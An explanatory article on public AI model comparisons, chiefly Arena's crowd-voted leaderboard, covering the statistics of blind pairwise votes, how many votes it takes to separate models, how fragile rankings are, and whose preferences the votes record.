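# Public AI model comparisons: popular appeal and diagnostic value

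## What makes a public AI comparison engaging, and what makes one diagnostic?

A public AI comparison is a test of AI models that people outside the laboratories can join or watch. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write replies to a user's requests (or "prompts"). Researchers usually test such models with benchmarks, in which they run every model through the same set of tasks, score the results by a fixed rule and publish the scores. In a public comparison, members of the public may write the questions and judge the answers, try to make a model misbehave, or watch models compete.

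### Three formats

The best-known example is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. It runs on blind pairwise votes, in which a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the names only after the vote, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, and then draws two new models for the next prompt.

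*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the method, explains that visitors who can't decide may keep chatting with both models or press "tie" or "both are bad", and that a keyword filter removes conversations that name a model or its maker. The founders asked for comparisons instead of marks because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading scheme, whereas a voter only has to pick the better of two answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count toward the ranking only if the visitor cast them blind. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests, turns the wins and losses into one score per model.

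Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, visitors earned points for making chatbots from several companies break their rules, for instance by getting one to reveal a credit card number it had been instructed to keep secret. An event like this produces a collection of successful attacks.

Game tournaments let the public watch models compete. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament between eight language models and streamed it with commentary from well-known players. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

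The organisers designed all of these evaluations to be engaging, so that many people would want to take part or watch. A diagnostic evaluation is meant to show which specific ability or failing a model has, and how strongly. For example, "Model A adds three-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time" is a diagnostic result, but "Model A came first" isn't unless someone explains what it takes to come first. An evaluation can be both engaging and diagnostic. A spelling bee draws an audience and also shows who can spell, because the organisers choose the words and the judges have a dictionary.

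### What a score can stand for

A high place in a public ranking might mean that people like a model's answers (preference), that the model can do difficult things (capability), that it avoids doing harm (safety), or that it is fun to watch (entertainment). A model can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. Voters may prefer a wrong answer to a right one, or a model that complies with a dangerous request to one that declines. A chess game in which both programs blunder their queens can be more fun to watch than a flawless draw.

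Arena's founders were fairly clear at the start that they were measuring preference. On a 2024 conference poster, Chiang and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric, and they acknowledged in their paper that the method assessed helpfulness and overlooked safety. When LMArena reintroduced itself in June 2025, it described the leaderboard as showing which models people genuinely prefer. A year later, in *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, thanked the community for votes "that allow us to evaluate real-world AI capabilities". This bigger claim may be partly true, since people presumably like correct answers and working code, but a count of preferences can't establish it alone.

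*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote that the issue arises whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that can't be measured directly. A ruler measures length more or less by definition, but no test measures mathematical ability that way. A software engineer and a cognitive scientist may want different things from a math test, and "best model" is an even vaguer term than "mathematical ability."

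*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A test needs to be reliable, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

Suppose 1,000 visitors each ask two models to translate a letter into a language the visitor can't read, and then vote for the better translation. Model A gets 620 votes. The next week another 1,000 visitors do the same and A gets 615. The test is reliable, and it is even valid as a measure of which translation looks better to people who can't read it. But it could be worthless as a measure of translation skill, and more votes wouldn't help. With 100,000 votes, we would know A's share to within about 0.3 percentage points, but we would know no more than before about which translation was right.

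Something similar happens in professional testing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks to check whether tests meant to measure the same trait ranked the models in similar ways. The accuracy score from BBQ, a set of questions meant to expose social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A model may therefore score well because it is good at reasoning, even if it is biased. This score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

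Academic benchmarks are therefore not a gold standard for evaluating the crowd's judgments. Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests sharing a label often agreed only weakly with one another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the review found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arena reports that it has always published confidence intervals with its scores, so on this point it has done better than most of the literature.

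*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual kinds of evidence that a score is valid. The tasks should cover the whole quality being measured, not just the part that is easy to test. The score should track some outside criterion, such as how the model performs in actual use. It should also correlate with other measures of the same quality and not with measures of unrelated qualities.

Arena's founders had Berkeley graduate students blindly re-judge a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and two weaker models, using a search engine to check facts. The crowd agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. This suggests that the votes carry real information about quality, but the contests were lopsided, so even a careless reader would often pick the right winner. Even so, the crowd agreed with the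 experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

### What a crowd brings, and what it costs

The first attraction is fresh questions. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can leak into training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Visitors to Arena bring their own prompts, and LMArena counted about 70% of each month's prompts as fresh. It concluded that no model could predict or plan for what it would face. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer who can't guess the next question can still learn what sort of answer visitors tend to like.

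Fresh questions also have no reference answers, so the visitors who ask them have to judge the responses, even when they asked because they didn't know the answer. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, but over a month each model faces different prompts and opponents. The organisers have to rely on random pairing, statistics and a lot of votes to compensate for those differences.

Breadth is the second attraction. By January 2024, Arena had votes on conversations in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. Few research teams could write such a varied test. But 77% of the conversations were in English, 5% in Chinese, and less than 2% in any other language.

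More importantly, an overall score is an average weighted by how often visitors happen to ask about each topic, and nobody chose that mix. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. If nine visitors in ten asked about films and the tenth about game programming, GPT-4 would win about 58% of battles overall. If those proportions were reversed, it would win about 92%, with no change in either model. Another version of GPT-4 judged the answers, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but the mix would affect the overall score for any pair of models whose relative strengths vary by topic.

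Cost also limits expert judging. The expert judges needed three to five minutes per battle. At that pace, the 240,000 votes that Arena had collected by January 2024 would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours of skilled work. Arena's voters are unpaid, but they get free access to models that might otherwise cost them money.

In return, the organisers give up most of their control over who takes part. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that chats on a website might not resemble what companies and specialists do with AI. LMArena later argued that unpaid votes are high-quality because they come from genuine interest. Interest may make voters put in more effort, but they can still be uninformed about the subject they are judging.

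Finally, public attention attracts more attention. Arena's early traffic was one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes whenever a new model or an updated leaderboard appeared. Developers want to reach that audience, so they supply new models, which draw more visitors. Public attention also affects the test itself. LMArena said in 2025 that it showed new models and top-voted models more often than others, partly to collect data on them faster and partly because visitors had come to see them. And once a high rank is good publicity, developers have a reason to aim for the rank itself, including by trying out unreleased versions on the site.

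The other formats involve different trade-offs. The organisers of a red-teaming event can decide which models to expose and what counts as a successful attack, but not how skilled the attackers are or what they try. Chess organisers control almost everything about the task and don't need a crowd to supply the questions or mark the answers.

### From student project to company

Arena began as a side project of PhD students and undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, May 2023), ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes from about a week. The winner was Vicuna, which the organisers had built. Blind voting is good protection against favouritism, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that Vicuna's makers and Arena's first visitors had similar tastes.

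The total had passed three million votes by April 2025, around the time the project became a company. The company raised $100 million in seed funding that spring, and in September 2025 it began selling a service called AI Evaluations, which gives businesses and AI developers detailed results based on user feedback. Voting remains free, and the paying customers include laboratories whose models the site ranks.

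In June 2026 Angelopoulos reported that Arena had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations, 10 million monthly visitors and $100 million in annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, noted that customers pay according to use, so this revenue is not guaranteed to continue. She gave the vote count only as "more than 10 million". Arena's totals imply at most about one vote for every eight conversations, so most conversations produce no vote. In October 2026 Arena announced a further $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

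Yupp tried much the same thing and failed. It opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million in funding and more than 500 models, let people compare answers for free, and hoped to sell the resulting data to AI laboratories. It attracted over 1.3 million users but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026) that some laboratories had paid for its evaluations, but never enough to sustain a business. Failory's newsletter post-mortem, *paid to use ai*, attributes the failure to users moving from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering, and to laboratories spending their money on data labelled by experts instead of the preferences of ordinary consumers.

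This can't be the whole explanation, because Arena was selling a lot of public feedback during the same months. Neither company's fate settles whether votes measure anything beyond preference, since customers may buy the public's opinions to find out how good a model is or to learn how to please the public. But Yupp shows that a million people can compare models without producing information that the models' makers will pay enough for.

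More participation in a public test can teach us more about a model, or it can just attract more attention. Another thousand voters may separate two models that had looked equal, or they may add precision to a number that nobody knows how to interpret. A new attacker at a red-teaming event might find a flaw that everyone else had missed, but a million more viewers of a chess final would not change the result.

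## How many votes does it take to tell two models apart?

The number of votes needed depends mostly on how closely matched the two models are. If voters prefer one model's answers 64% of the time, about 100 votes will usually show which model they prefer. If they prefer it 50.3% of the time, it takes more than 200,000. Models ranked next to each other near the top of Arena's leaderboard are often closer to the 50.3% case.

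### From votes to scores

Arena has used the Bradley–Terry model since December 2023. It gives each competitor one strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each vote, the formula gives the probability of the outcome that occurred. The software adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the strengths to maximize the total. With only two models, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses, so 640 wins and 360 losses give ln(640/360), or about 0.58. With many models there is no such shortcut, but at the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents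 it met equals its actual number. A model that earned its wins against strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one that earned as many against weak ones.

Arena then multiplies the strengths by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant, which puts them in the range of chess players' Elo ratings. Arena calls this step "purely cosmetic". On the new scale, a lead of *d* points means

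P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and the gap of 0.58 becomes 100 points. The constant is arbitrary. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that the site fixed one older model, Mixtral-8x7b, at 1,114 and placed everything else relative to it. A score of 1507 has no meaning until there is another score to compare it with.

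The formula doesn't account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each side. The handling of ties affects the scores considerably. If A wins 400 battles, B wins 300 and another 300 are ties, counting ties as half-wins gives A 55% and a lead of 35 points, while discarding them gives A 57% and a lead of 50 points.

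### Intervals and ranks

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, so 1507 ±5 means a range from 1502 to 1512. If Arena repeatedly drew new random votes from the same source and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes from that source would produce.

Until July 2025, Arena computed its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It resampled the existing votes at random, refitted the scores, repeated this many times and measured the spread. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a formula based on the central limit theorem now gives nearly the same intervals with a fraction of the computation. The same update gave less weight to common matchups and more to rare ones, so that models with many votes don't dominate the fit. This widened the intervals and produced more ties.

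Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), published the same month, gave a good reason to reweight. It described a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to some of the votes and checked the rankings against the rest. Bradley–Terry did well only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was the most consistent when those numbers were uneven.

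In December 2025, LMArena released Arena-Rank, the open-source package that computes its leaderboards, so outsiders can recompute the scores from the votes the company has published.

As for ranks, Arena used to let models share one if their intervals overlapped. Since November 2025, Arena has given every model its own "raw rank", based on the score alone, next to a "rank spread" that shows the best and worst rank the model could have:

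- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval.

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their confidence intervals don't. If model A's interval is entirely above model C's, but model B's overlaps both, then A's rank spread is 1–2 and C's is 2–3. A and C count as tied because they share rank 2, even though the votes separate them.

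### How many votes a direct comparison needs

Suppose an organiser has only two models and wants to know which one voters prefer. Before collecting votes, she has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance (if the models are equally popular, she'll declare a winner only 5% of the time) and 80% power (if one really is ahead by the stated amount, she'll detect it 80% of the time). If the better model wins a share *p* of the votes, she needs about

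n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

votes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a 100-point lead, *p* is 0.64, and the formula gives (1.384/0.14)², or about 98.

| Lead in Arena points | Share of votes the leader wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
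| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |

For small leads, halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. The table counts only votes that pick a winner. If a third of voters choose "tie" and the organiser discards those votes, she needs 50% more battles.

Arena's own minimum is much lower than most of these figures. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model joins the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. A thousand direct votes would be enough to detect a lead of about 31 points.

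### Learning from shared opponents

Arena doesn't collect thousands of votes on each pair. If a model with 27,000 votes was compared with 100 opponents equally often, it would have only 270 votes against any one of them. The Bradley–Terry model also uses the other 26,730 to estimate the gap between that pair. If A is 30 points above C and B is 20 points above C, then A should be 10 points above B, even if A and B have never been compared directly.

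Comparing A and B through C is less precise because A's lead over C and B's lead over C are both uncertain, and the errors add up. With three models this close together, detecting a 10-point lead through C alone would take about 19,000 votes on A versus C and another 19,000 on B versus C, or 38,000 in total, instead of 9,500 direct votes. But each of those votes also helps to place A or B against every other model on the site, so indirect comparison can be efficient when there are hundreds of models to rank.

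A vote provides more information when the two models are closely matched. When one model is 400 points ahead, it wins 91% of the time, and each vote provides only about a third as much information as a vote between equally rated models.

If a model mostly faces opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already well known, its interval is about ±681 points divided by the square root of its number of votes. This formula gives ±4.1 points for 27,189 votes and ±10.4 for 4,262. Arena printed ±5 and ±10 for models with those totals. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the formula gives ±22.

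### Which orders the 2026 tables support

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints the leaderboard every week. In its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ("weekly ranking of large AI models") table for 31 August to 6 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with a score of 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ±4 from 72,099 votes, and the tenth model scored 1492.

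To judge a lead, we need the uncertainty of the difference. If the two errors are independent, which is only roughly true here, the margins combine as √(5² + 4²) = 6.4. Fable 5's lead was therefore 2 ± 6.4 points, so it may well have been behind. The table supports placing Fable 5 above each of the models from sixth to tenth, but not any particular order among the first five.

By the week of 16 to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the new leader. IT之家 listed it at 1527 ±10 on 4,262 votes, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 1520 ±5 on 27,193 votes. A week earlier, IT之家 had put the gap between them at 4 points.

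| Week in 2026 | Comparison | Lead | 95% range for the lead | Order supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Aug–6 Sept | 1st over 2nd | 2 | −4 to 8 | No |
| 31 Aug–6 Sept | 1st over 5th | 8 | −3 to 19 | No |
| 31 Aug–6 Sept | 1st over 10th | 15 | 8 to 22 | Yes |
| 16–22 Nov | 1st over 2nd | 7 | −4 to 18 | No |
| 16–22 Nov | 1st over 3rd | 14 | 1 to 27 | Barely |
| 16–22 Nov | 1st over 5th | 21 | 9 to 33 | Yes |
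| 16–22 Nov | 5th over 10th | 5 | −2 to 12 | No |

That barely significant difference could be due to chance. A top ten has 45 pairs, and if all ten models were equally strong, about two pairs would still pass a 5% test by luck. Carbon's interval also overlaps with that of the third model, Gemini 4 Neon, so they count as tied under Arena's stricter method. Neon's rank spread runs from first to at least tenth.

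杨 (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that first place had changed hands twice in under two months, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Argon and then to Carbon. The November table supports the first change, since Argon was 14 ±8 points above Opus 5.5, but it doesn't yet support the second. Carbon is still the best guess for first place, and if sampling error were the only problem, there would be about an 89% chance that it is ahead of Argon. But a direct test would need about 19,000 votes to detect a 7-point lead reliably, and Carbon had fewer than a quarter that many against all its opponents combined.

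New models' scores need extra caution because readers tend to notice the models that start high. If 20 equally good newcomers each have an interval of ±10, the luckiest will, on average, score nearly 10 points too high. At the start of August, IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had entered in fifth place with 1496 points, only 13 behind the leader. Five weeks later it was 22nd with 1480. Luck may not explain the whole drop, but a fall of 17 places on a loss of 16 points shows how crowded this part of the table is.

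### How two votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a ranking. There are too many combinations to try, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores to see whether the order had flipped. The refit confirms every flip they report, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also flip the order.

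In a dataset of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes changed which model ranked first. GPT-4-1106-preview moved up from second place, overtaking GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The deleted votes were from battles it had lost to Vicuna-13b, which ranked 43rd, and to a model that ranked 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

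Deleting one or two votes can change which model ranks first, but this matters little if the top models were nearly tied. A model with 10,000 votes, mostly against near-equals, might have an interval of about ±7 points. Deleting one loss to an opponent 200 points weaker raises its score by about 0.05 points. Deleting two raises it by 0.1, which is enough to take first place if it was trailing by less than that. But a lead of under 0.1 points is so much smaller than the ±7 margin that it was never evidence that one model was better.

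The researchers chose to delete the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. When they instead deleted a random 1%, the original leader stayed first in 77 of 100 runs. With a random 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of runs. Confidence intervals measure this sort of random variation, so a ranking can look stable by that standard and still depend on a handful of unusual votes.

A tougher version of the test used the ranks that Arena derived from overlapping intervals at the time. Deleting 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, was enough to change which models shared first place. This is more worrying, since the ranks were supposed to account for uncertainty. Still, any rule with a sharp cutoff will have borderline cases, and a few votes can separate two intervals that barely overlap.

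Huang and colleagues also compared datasets by the percentage of votes they had to delete to change first place. Chatbot Arena was the most fragile at 0.003%. The least fragile was MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, at 2.7% (92 of 3,355 votes). The researchers suggest that expert judges and better questions may explain the difference. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because MT-bench had only six models, so there were fewer chances of a near-tie at the top, and because the percentages depend heavily on the size of the dataset. In the example above, shifting the score by the full ±7 would take about 130 deletions, or 1.3% of the votes. With a million votes, the margin would be ten times smaller, and shifting the score by that margin would take only 0.13% of the votes. The bigger dataset therefore looks more fragile even though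 its scores are more precise. The sports data in the same study may be an example of this. Deleting 6 of 278 tennis matches (2.2%) was enough to change first place, as was deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games (0.02%).

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes and reversing them. On the same Chatbot Arena data, their search changed the leader by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Reversing a vote is the most efficient because it removes a win from one side and gives one to the other. (Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions, perhaps because the teams handled ties differently.)

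Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter goal: raising the lower of two neighbouring models until its whole interval lay above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the Chatbot Arena data, it took 12 reversals, compared with one to swap the scores. They used a simplified formula for the intervals, so the factor of 13 may not hold for Arena's own intervals.

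The ranking as a whole was much more stable than its first place. After reversing 30 votes, chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, the new order still had a rank correlation of about 0.985 with the old one (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical). With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs had swapped order. A few odd votes hardly affect whether a model ranks near the top or in the middle.

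Removing an entire model had a bigger effect, which is the downside of inferring strength through shared opponents. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every battle involving the most influential model, about 6% of the data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by 10 places, and the top ten changed too. They present the result as a warning about retiring old models. Arena's practice is safer because it still counts a retired model's old battles toward its opponents' scores. But a retired model can't collect new votes, so it can't serve as a shared opponent for new models.

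### What the interval leaves out

The usual formulas assume that votes are independent draws from one fixed source, but repeated votes by the same person may not be independent. Suppose a model's 27,000 votes came from 9,000 people who each judged it three times, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's votes. An interval of ±5 should then be about ±6. Random pairing helps keep this correction small, since a regular visitor sees many different models. The correction would be larger if a few enthusiasts cast most of the votes.

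Before fitting the scores, Arena limits the number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. The intervals around the scores don't account for deliberate rigging.

The source of the votes can also change. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. These sessions involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding. The additional votes tighten the intervals, as Arena noted, but they also changed what the score measures. Arena found two new biases, which it now adjusts for. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

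A modest shift in the mix of prompts can outweigh the gaps between the top models. A model that beats its rival 55% of the time on coding and 49% on everything else leads by about 1 point if coding makes up 20% of prompts, and by about 10 if it makes up 40%. In the November table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 both have 1503 points, but people have been voting on the first since February, and the second had only just been added.

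Arena says its scores "remain unbiased" however often it shows each model, because of its reweighting. Reweighting can correct for how often Arena pairs two models, but not for the fact that visitors in spring asked different questions from visitors in autumn.

Finally, the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. It gives each competitor one strength score, so it can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of those wins came 60% of the time and all three pairs met equally often, the best fit would give all three the same strength and predict 50% for every contest. More votes would shrink the intervals around these strengths without improving the predictions. Real models probably don't form such neat circles, but their strengths vary by task, and voters disagree about what makes an answer good.

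### What to print instead of a strict order

The simplest improvement would be to display the rank spread more prominently than the raw rank. Another would be to sort models into tiers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2025) proposes a method that treats ties as a separate outcome and groups models by performance. Tiers are easy to read, but someone has to draw the boundaries, which is awkward when model A can't be separated from B, or B from C, but A is clearly better than C. A table showing which models each model has reliably beaten would avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to read.

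A leaderboard could also rank models by a cautious estimate of their skill. LLM Stats, another site that ranks models by blind votes, subtracts three standard errors from each model's estimated skill and publishes only the result. By that rule, Carbon and Argon would have tied in November at about 1512. This discourages hasty announcements about newcomers, but a better model can also rank below a worse one just because fewer people have tried it.

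Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest using their fragility scores to warn the site when a handful of votes could change the leader. The site could then postpone the update or collect more votes on the pairs that matter. Huang and colleagues would rather improve the votes, by asking people how confident they are and sending specialised questions to voters who can judge the answers.

These displays would help little if readers mistook a small lead for a large one. In November, the first model was 26 points ahead of the tenth, so it would be expected to win about 54 of every 100 votes against the tenth and 51 of every 100 against the second. A column with those two numbers would be easier to understand than the scores, and it would show how little most readers lose by choosing the second-place model.

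## Whose preferences does a crowd-voted ranking record?

Arena's scores describe the preferences of the people who vote there, on the questions they choose to ask. Anyone can vote, and there is little public information about who does. The vote log that the site's operators released in August 2024 identifies voters only by a scrambled identifier based on a network address, which may make two colleagues in one office look like one voter, or one person with a phone and a laptop look like two. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, used a later release that doesn't identify voters, so they had to treat each vote as coming from a different person.

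### Who votes and what they ask

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found about 1.8 million votes from 492,000 identifiers in the 2024 log, an average of fewer than four per identifier. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes they analysed, so a few thousand devices or networks had an outsized influence.

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard that admits only verified users with one account each. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age was 31, 89% had a college degree, and 7% were 55 or older. Arena's voters may be similar, but its public data isn't enough to confirm this.

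We know more about the questions people ask. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, 26% of new prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% maths. Slightly more than half were in English, down from 77% in the founders' early count. On Scale AI's site, where people vote in the middle of ordinary chats, coding made up only 12% of prompts.

LMArena also classed 37% of the prompts as hard, using labels assigned by a language model. In LMArena's test, 79% of the prompts the model marked as hard were in fact hard, but it identified only 60% of the hard prompts. If those rates held across the site, the true share would be 0.37 × 0.79 / 0.60, or about 49%. That estimate also depends on other language models, which supplied the reference labels for the test.

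Many prompts are trivial. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reprints one from Arena that reads "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One answer treated the 11 as a joke, so a voter could reasonably have voted based on charm. In Chen and colleagues' sample, a quarter of the votes were on single English prompts with no label for complexity, problem-solving, code or maths, and 9% were on prompts that recur very often. Both models may answer such easy questions equally well, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that ties then depend more on the question than on the models' abilities.

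### Do experts vote the same way?

In the founders' 2024 check, the crowd agreed with graduate students in 73% to 83% of battles. The models in that check are long out of date, but two specialised voting sites have since run similar checks.

*BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site where voters compare programs written by AI models and can run them before voting. Two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 conversations. One agreed with the original voters in 80% of cases and the other in 86%. The two agreed with each other in 83%, so each agreed with the crowd about as often as with the other.

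*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) used animations of walking figures made of moving dots. The crowd agreed with the experts in 84% to 89% of head-to-head comparisons, but the experts agreed with each other in about 95%.

Both results are encouraging, but these voters could see whether the program ran or the figure walked. A voter who asks Arena's text models about a drug interaction can't check the answer just by looking at it.

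On some questions, experts disagree too much to serve as a standard. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two participants agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If 70% of experts favoured the same report in each pair, two randomly chosen experts would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge who always sided with the majority would then match a single expert only 70% of the time, so low agreement between a crowd and an expert on such a task wouldn't show that the crowd was wrong.

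Another approach is to let only experts vote. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 active researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on research proposals written by AI systems. Readers know whose preferences this ranking records, but the ranking depends on the tastes of just 105 people, who cast nearly 60 votes each on average.

### Arena Expert

In November 2025, Arena launched Arena Expert, a ranking that counts votes on "only the hardest prompts from expert users". *Introducing Hard Prompts*, by Li, Chiang and Dunlap, describes an earlier category in which prompts counted as harder if they met more criteria, such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. Arena Expert also selects votes by prompt, and the voters are anonymous, so an "expert" seems to be someone who asks an expert-level question, not someone whose credentials Arena has checked.

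Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, published in December 2025, compared the expert and general scores of 139 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on the general ranking and 1545 on expert prompts. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and 1440. Based on these scores, Grok would be expected to win about 51% of votes between the two on the general ranking, but Opus would be expected to win about 65% on expert prompts.

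"Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than overall, while other models scored 9 points lower. This makes sense if ordinary questions don't need much thought. When Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without thinking, it similarly found that thinking helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to affect the ranking much.

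The exact gaps may be unreliable. Opus 4.5 had the largest expert advantage of the 139 models, so luck may have inflated it. It also gained 85 points with thinking turned off but only about 52 with it on, the opposite of the general pattern. Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but the expert ranking uses different questions as well as different voters. To know which matters more, we would need experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same answers.

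### Two electorates with the same results

Even if Arena knew exactly who its voters were, one ranking might not serve them all. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, illustrate this with six models, *a* to *f*, and two imaginary electorates:

- In the divided electorate, 60% of voters rank the models *abcdef*, from best to worst, and 40% rank them *fedcba*.
- In the mixed electorate, there are ten equal groups, which rank the models *abcfde*, *cbdfea*, *cdafbe*, *aebfdc*, *bedfac*, *adefcb*, *adefbc*, *bcefad*, *bcefda* and *acdfeb*.

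In both the divided and the mixed electorate, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing by 60% to 40%. In the mixed electorate, for example, *a* beats *b* in the first, third, fourth, sixth, seventh and tenth groups, and every other pairing also splits six groups to four. The Bradley–Terry model is fitted only to these results, so it gives both electorates the same ranking, *abcdef*, no matter how many votes are collected.

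Now suppose each voter tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed electorate, *a* is the favourite of 50% of voters, *b* of 30% and *c* of 20%, so everyone finds their favourite. In the divided electorate, 40% of voters try only the three models they like least.

The missing information is which votes came from the same person. In the divided electorate, everyone who prefers *f* to *a* also prefers *f* to *b*, but in the mixed one none of them do. Two linked votes per person would therefore distinguish electorates that a million unlinked votes would not.

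The proposed remedy comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A list of *k* models is "locally stable" if, for every model left off it, at most 1/*k* of voters prefer that model to everything on the list. In the divided electorate, the list of *a*, *b* and *c* fails because 40% of voters prefer *f* to all three, which is above the limit of one-third. Replacing *c* with *f* fixes this, since the list then includes every voter's favourite (*a* for 60%, *f* for 40%). A ranking is locally stable if its top two, top three and every longer list from the top pass the test.

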